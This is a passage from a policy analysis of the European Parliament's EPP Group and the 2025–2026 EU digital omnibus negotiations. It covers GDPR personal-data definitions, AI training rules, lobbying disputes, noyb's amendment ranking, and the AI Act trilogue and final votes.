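The EPP Group's spokeswoman Lena Düpont said the data omnibus would clarify what counts as personal data, but opponents said it would narrow the definition. The Socialists asked in their letter whether the GDPR would still have "any addressees at all".

Both sides rely on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular for comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. For a recipient like Deloitte, that depends on whether it can realistically identify the people who commented. The Board, which could identify them, still had to tell them in advance who might receive their comments.

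The Commission presented its definition as bringing the GDPR into line with this ruling, according to Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, disagreed. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026*, adopted on 10 February 2026, they urged lawmakers not to adopt the definition. They said it would "clearly go beyond" the Court's rulings and significantly narrow the concept of personal data, as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide through secondary rules when coded data stop being personal.

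One sentence in the proposal shows where the two readings differ. Under it, data would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people concerned. But in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court reasoned that if a repair business could link a number to a car's owner, the number was personal data for that business and, indirectly, for the carmaker that supplied it.

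An app company might hold location records under code numbers and sell them to a data broker that can match them to names. Under the Court's 2023 reasoning, the records would be personal data for the app company as well as for the broker. Under the proposal, the app company could argue that they were not personal data in its hands and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The proposal mostly restates the law for a research company that receives coded hospital records and does not share them. But it narrows the law when data are passed on to others, so the authorities have the stronger argument on this point.

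noyb went further and said the GDPR would no longer cover even online advertising. That is a worst case. The GDPR's definition already names online identifiers as a way of identifying someone, and an advertising company would still have to show that it could not identify the people it tracks.

A draft that circulated among governments in early 2026 removed the new definition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. Critics on the other side thought the Council was giving up too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that the Council's text left the difficult questions to the same regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary.

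### Personal data in AI training

The EPP Group wanted the law to spell out how companies could use personal data to train AI. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, companies can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases, so the authorities saw no need for a special provision. noyb called the Commission's plan a "free pass" to use personal data for AI without consent.

If the authorities are right about the current law, that description overstates the change, because some companies can already train on personal data without consent. The new provision would mainly help companies that are unsure whether a regulator would agree with them. However, regulators and courts could come to treat a case-by-case test as a general permission. The proposal keeps the test and adds an unconditional right to object, but that right is of limited use to people who do not know their data are in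 a training set.

The exception for sensitive data is a larger change, because the GDPR generally forbids companies to use such data. EDRi wrote that the proposal would allow "unchecked use" of people's most intimate data for AI training. The text is narrower, since it covers data that turn up incidentally and requires safeguards. But training text from the open internet will almost certainly include information about some people's illnesses, beliefs and sexual orientation, so the exception would matter to most developers of large models.

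The authorities supported parts of the reform, including common templates for reporting data breaches, a shared definition of scientific research, and an exception for biometric checks that the user alone controls.

Uber drivers have used the right to see their own data to defend their rights as workers. The proposal would also let organisations refuse requests made for that purpose. Turki (2026) reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the package would weaken employees' data rights.

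### Lobbying and the dispute over Aura Salla

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that 69% of the Commission's 2025 meetings they analysed were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations, according to Soares. In *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, they also compared the proposals with the positions of large technology companies and found a close match.

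The meeting count shows that businesses had far more access, but not that this access changed the text. Some imbalance is to be expected, because many more companies than campaign groups have to follow these laws. A proposal that matches a lobby's wishes is also weak evidence of influence when many others wanted the same thing, and several governments and dozens of European companies had asked for a delay to the AI Act. The organisations' account of one consultation is stronger evidence. According to Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, the consultation had 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. The organisers of a consultation also used an online poll to ask which rules were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry", and people who were not in the room had no say.

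The dispute reached the EPP Group in February 2026, when the Parliament's industry committee appointed Aura Salla as its rapporteur on the data omnibus. Salla had been Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023. In a letter published in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), seven watchdog organisations asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. They wrote that she had lobbied the Parliament on privacy rules for Meta, which had received seven GDPR fines in five years, totalling €2.6 billion. She had met Meta's lobbyists in September 2024 and January 2025. The organisations also said that she had not listed her work for Meta as a potential conflict of interest in the declaration that rapporteurs must make.

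The complaint about the declaration is the most serious, because it concerns a duty under the Parliament's code of conduct. Declarations let colleagues judge a member's links to a former employer for themselves. A past job does not show that a member is still acting for that employer, and rapporteurs' offices routinely meet large companies. Salla kept the post, and noyb still listed her as the committee's co-rapporteur in October 2026.

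### noyb's ranking of the amendments

On 12 October 2026 noyb published a ranking of members of the Parliament by the amendments they had tabled to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the data omnibus. In *Ranking* (2026), noyb said it had sorted more than 1,000 amendments by whether they would mean more or less privacy, and had graded them on simplification. A group's privacy score is the number of its amendments that would strengthen privacy minus the number that would weaken it. The table gives the counts from GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the website noyb built for the purpose. It omits amendments that count neither way, and its last column is calculated from the other figures.

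| Group | Weaken privacy | Strengthen privacy | Score | Share of these that weaken privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 25 | +17 | 24% |
| S&D | 25 | 37 | +12 | 40% |
| The Left | 12 | 24 | +12 | 33% |
| Renew Europe | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| ESN | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Non-attached | 12 | 7 | −5 | 63% |
| PfE | 49 | 24 | −25 | 67% |
| ECR | 89 | 25 | −64 | 78% |
| EPP Group | 248 | 24 | −224 | 91% |

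The EPP Group's score of −224 exaggerates its distance from the others, because it is the largest group and tabled the most amendments. But it also ranks worst on the share of its amendments that would weaken privacy, a measure that does not depend on group size. Renew's even split fits its position in November 2025, when it accepted part of the package and opposed the rest.

noyb is a party to this dispute, and its own staff decided what counted as weakening privacy. The score gives a small change to a reporting form the same weight as a change to the definition of personal data. It also measures what members proposed and not what the Parliament adopted. A neutral coder would probably move some amendments between columns, but would have to move at least 80 of the EPP Group's from weakening to strengthening to bring its score level with that of the ECR.

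noyb's headline asked who in the Parliament fights for privacy "and who for Big Tech", and the counts cannot answer the second half of that question. An amendment that weakens privacy may help a small European firm as much as Meta, and members may table it because they think the current rule is pointless. The individual scores do show that the EPP Group's result does not rest on Salla. She scored −35, and seven other members scored lower, all of them from the EPP Group, with Axel Voss last at −67.

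## How the EPP Group shaped the Parliament's decisions

The EPP Group held only one of the two rapporteur posts on the AI omnibus, so its rapporteur, Arba Kokalari, had to agree the Parliament's draft with the other, Michael McNamara of Renew. Their text contained only the points both could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the other groups' negotiators then published amendments to it.

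### Fixed dates and the March votes

The draft mainly changed when the high-risk duties would start. Kokalari and McNamara removed the Commission's power to bring the duties forward once standards were ready, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines*. They fixed the start at the latest dates the Commission had proposed, which were 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

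Fixed dates would let a company plan for a known day and give it the longest delay the Commission had offered, even if the standards were ready in early 2027. In June 2025 Kokalari had asked for a pause only if the standards were late, but the draft no longer made the length of the delay depend on when they were ready.

Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that EU governments adopted the Council's position on 13 March with the same dates as Parliament's, and that both institutions feared the Commission's version would leave companies unsure when the rules would start. Earlier in the Council's talks, Stieffatre's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* had described governments as moving towards a stricter text than the Commission's.

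The rapporteurs also reversed part of the Commission's simplification. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, which law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) calls a central point of contention. The committees' report softened the duty instead. Companies that develop or use AI would have to support better AI literacy among their staff, while the Commission and member states would promote it in society, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The report also brought back simplified registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Kokalari, whose group was campaigning against red tape, put her name to both changes.

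The two committees adopted the report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* quotes McNamara as calling it a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". On 26 March the plenary made the report the Parliament's negotiating mandate by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The EPP Group, the groups to its right and the non-attached members have about 409 seats between them, so at least 160 of the votes in favour came from the centre and the left.

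Members of that majority disagreed about how far to go. The ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* said the national-conservative group had supported the compromise "with clear reservations". The group complained of a growing gap between what the EPP Group and Renew said in public about cutting regulation and how they voted.

### The dispute over products

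When the trilogue of 28 April began, the Parliament and the Council already agreed on the dates but disagreed about AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and toys. The Parliament's mandate called for lighter AI Act duties for such products and for the Commission to fill any gaps by updating the product laws.

The Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, and the Council refused. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the twelve laws in Section A, which include those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Most of these duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules for those sectors. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) cites a report that the talks broke down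 over the proposed move at around two in the morning, after some twelve hours.

This demand came mainly from the EPP. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* describes the group's demands as a sticking point. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party belongs to the EPP, had recently backed looser rules for industrial AI, and the German manufacturer Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei of the Socialists objected that moving all the laws would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", and suggested looking for alternatives with the Council.

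The Greens blamed the EPP Group for the failure. Their negotiator, Kim van Sparrentak, called it "a German EPP coup together with the far right" in Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*. According to the statement, Kokalari had delayed the talks for hours, and Henna Virkkunen, for the Commission, had then proposed a two-week break. The statement also alleged that the orders had come from Merz and Ursula von der Leyen. Kokalari replied that the Parliament had given its negotiators a strong mandate to simplify the Act. "The Council needs to show that they are serious about cutting bureaucracy", she said, Bracy reported.

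Kokalari was right that the demand for lighter product rules had a basis in the mandate, which had passed with many votes from the centre and the left. But the mandate did not specify how long negotiators should hold out for those rules when the delay was at risk. Merz's public support for the demand does not show that he ordered anyone to stop the talks. The Greens said in their own statement that part of Renew also wanted the exemption, which undercuts the idea that only the EPP Group and the far right were involved.

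Holding out put the EPP Group's main aim, the delay, at risk because the omnibus had to be in force by 2 August. The former negotiator Laura Caroli warned that the stalemate could defeat the omnibus and undermine the work on standards. DIGITALEUROPE, an interested party, welcomed the extra time and said a better deal could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs.

### The deal of 7 May

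Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, eight days after the talks had failed. The EPP Group got a full exemption for only one of the twelve product laws, the machinery law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and that the Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery law.

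Suppose a factory robot uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the original Act, its manufacturer would have had to meet both the machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Now only the machinery law applies, so how well the robot's AI is regulated will depend on what the Commission adds to that law. According to the EPP Group, Axel Voss, its negotiator in the Civil Liberties committee, said after the deal that lawmakers should generally avoid additional AI requirements in sectoral laws. If the Commission followed that advice for machinery, it would be harder to keep the "equivalent level of health and safety" promised in the deal.

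Medical devices, toys, lifts and boats stay under the AI Act. Where a sector's own law already has similar requirements for AI, the Commission can use secondary rules to remove the overlapping AI Act duties. Manufacturers get no relief until it does.

A narrower definition of "safety component" may help more companies. Under the new text, AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. For example, the high-risk duties would probably not apply to software that predicts which floor a lift should wait on, but would probably still apply to software that detects a person between the doors. The change addresses Kokalari's complaint in March about AI features in safe products.

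### The final vote

The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). Before the plenary vote, the Patriots for Europe tabled a motion to reject the deal. The ECR proposed several amendments, including one to exempt pre-market research and testing, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The Patriots' motion failed by 468 votes to 135, and the ECR's amendments never came to a vote because a majority backed the deal as it stood.

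On 16 June the Parliament adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table shows how each group voted, according to HowTheyVote.eu.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP Group | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| PfE | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| ESN | 0 | 0 | 22 |
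| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the EPP Group cast 135 of the 174 abstentions. Piotr Müller, for the ECR, said in the debate that his group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations also thought it did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left, by contrast, said there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". But they welcomed a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and most Greens voted for the law.

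Some abstentions followed national lines. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reported that the French members of Renew and the Socialists had largely abstained. Across all groups, 57 of the 73 French members who took part in the vote abstained.

The law would have passed by 256 to 57 without the EPP Group's votes if all other members had voted as they did. The EPP Group was the most united of the large groups. The law's other support came from the Socialists, Renew and most Greens rather than from the right. The Socialists had said in November 2025 that they opposed "any delay", but 114 of the 129 who voted accepted one.

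The Council gave its approval on 29 June at a meeting of employment, health and consumer ministers in Luxembourg (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026).

### How the law compares with the group's aims

The next table compares the Commission's proposal with the law on five issues. The Parliament's positions come from its announcements of the March votes, and most of the final terms from its announcement of the June vote.

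| Issue | Commission's proposal | EPP Group's stated aim | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | after a Commission decision, by 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (products) at the latest | more time and predictable dates | fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | as the Parliament wanted |
| AI in regulated products | AI Act duties kept, with a later start | product laws instead of the AI Act | lighter AI Act duties where product laws apply | exemption for machinery; possible relief for other products |
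| Registration of systems judged not high-risk | none | fewer reporting duties | simplified registration | simpler registration, with less information required |
| Labelling of AI content by systems already on the market | from 2 February 2027 | more time for companies in general | from 2 November 2026 | from 2 December 2026 |
| "Nudifier" apps | no ban | a ban on harmful uses, not on the technology | ban, except for systems with effective safeguards | ban from 2 December 2026, also covering child sexual abuse material |

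The product rules come closest to being the EPP Group's own win. The group fought for them against the Council and secured the machinery exemption, though Merz and part of Renew also supported it. The exemption was a small part of what the group had sought. McNamara described it as "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards".

The delay was the group's biggest priority, but the group was only one of several actors responsible for it. The Commission proposed it, governments had asked for it before the group did, and the Council and a liberal co-rapporteur wanted the same fixed dates. Kokalari may have helped the Parliament settle its position quickly, which mattered because of the August deadline, but the votes alone cannot show how much difference that made.

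The group generally wanted more time for companies, but on labelling they got two months less than the Commission had offered. The ban on nudifier apps followed a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. McNamara and the Greens had made the ban a priority. Voss also supported it, saying the group had been careful to target harmful uses.

Two smaller results match requests in the group's position paper of October 2025. The law gives small mid-caps some of the relief that smaller firms have, as the Commission had already proposed. It also commits the Commission to giving its AI Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to the Parliament's official summary. The group had wanted staff and money at least doubled, which is a much harder standard to meet than "adequate".

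Critics who wanted more deregulation were unimpressed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gained more time. This is fair for most companies launching a stand-alone system after December 2027, because they will face largely the same duties as under the original Act. It is less accurate for makers of machinery and for providers whose older systems stay exempt.

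Industry's complaints went beyond AI. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarised Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's whole simplification programme. Many found the programme too slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said that efforts to cut burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

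### The data omnibus

The AI omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to adoption. The Parliament still had no position on the data omnibus more than a year after the Commission proposed it. The data omnibus had no deadline like 2 August 2026 to force a compromise, and the groups disagreed about more of its text.

The EPP Group again had a member in a leading role, as Aura Salla is the industry committee's rapporteur, working with a co-rapporteur. Their draft report left some issues open because the groups partly disagreed, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break, your rights are not*. The Parliament also requested an impact assessment because the Commission had not done one, though EDRi understood that it would be limited and not focus mainly on fundamental rights. Members then tabled 1,840 amendments.

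Governments also took longer than planned. The Council expected to settle its position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as the Czech industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus: Council Negotiations Postponed* (2026). In 2025, six of the eight had supported delaying the AI Act or been open to it. This time business groups welcomed the postponement. AAVIT and more than 30 other associations had signed a joint appeal about the package.

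The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The EPP Group had welcomed the Commission's plan to clarify that definition. If the Parliament supports the Commission's wording, its negotiators will have to persuade the Council to accept it.

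On AI training, the governments are closer to the EPP Group. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that they want to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. The Council's position would also reduce the number of cookie banners, though not by too much. Rudl expected the position to be controversial.

The Parliament then paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP Group, according to *Digital Omnibus: Politiska motsättningar bromsar EU:s förenklingsarbete* ("Political divisions slow the EU's simplification work"), which the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise published on 7 December 2026. The confederation is a business lobby that was promoting seven amendments with its Nordic counterparts to strengthen the package. It therefore had an interest in drawing attention to the delay, but little obvious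 reason to blame the EPP Group, whose stated aims were close to its own.

A few of the EPP Group's amendments would strengthen privacy. The ranking by noyb does not show what caused the pause. The Council has been ready to negotiate since October, but the Parliament would struggle to agree on a mandate without the EPP Group. On the AI omnibus, by contrast, all but one of the group's 168 voting members supported the final deal.
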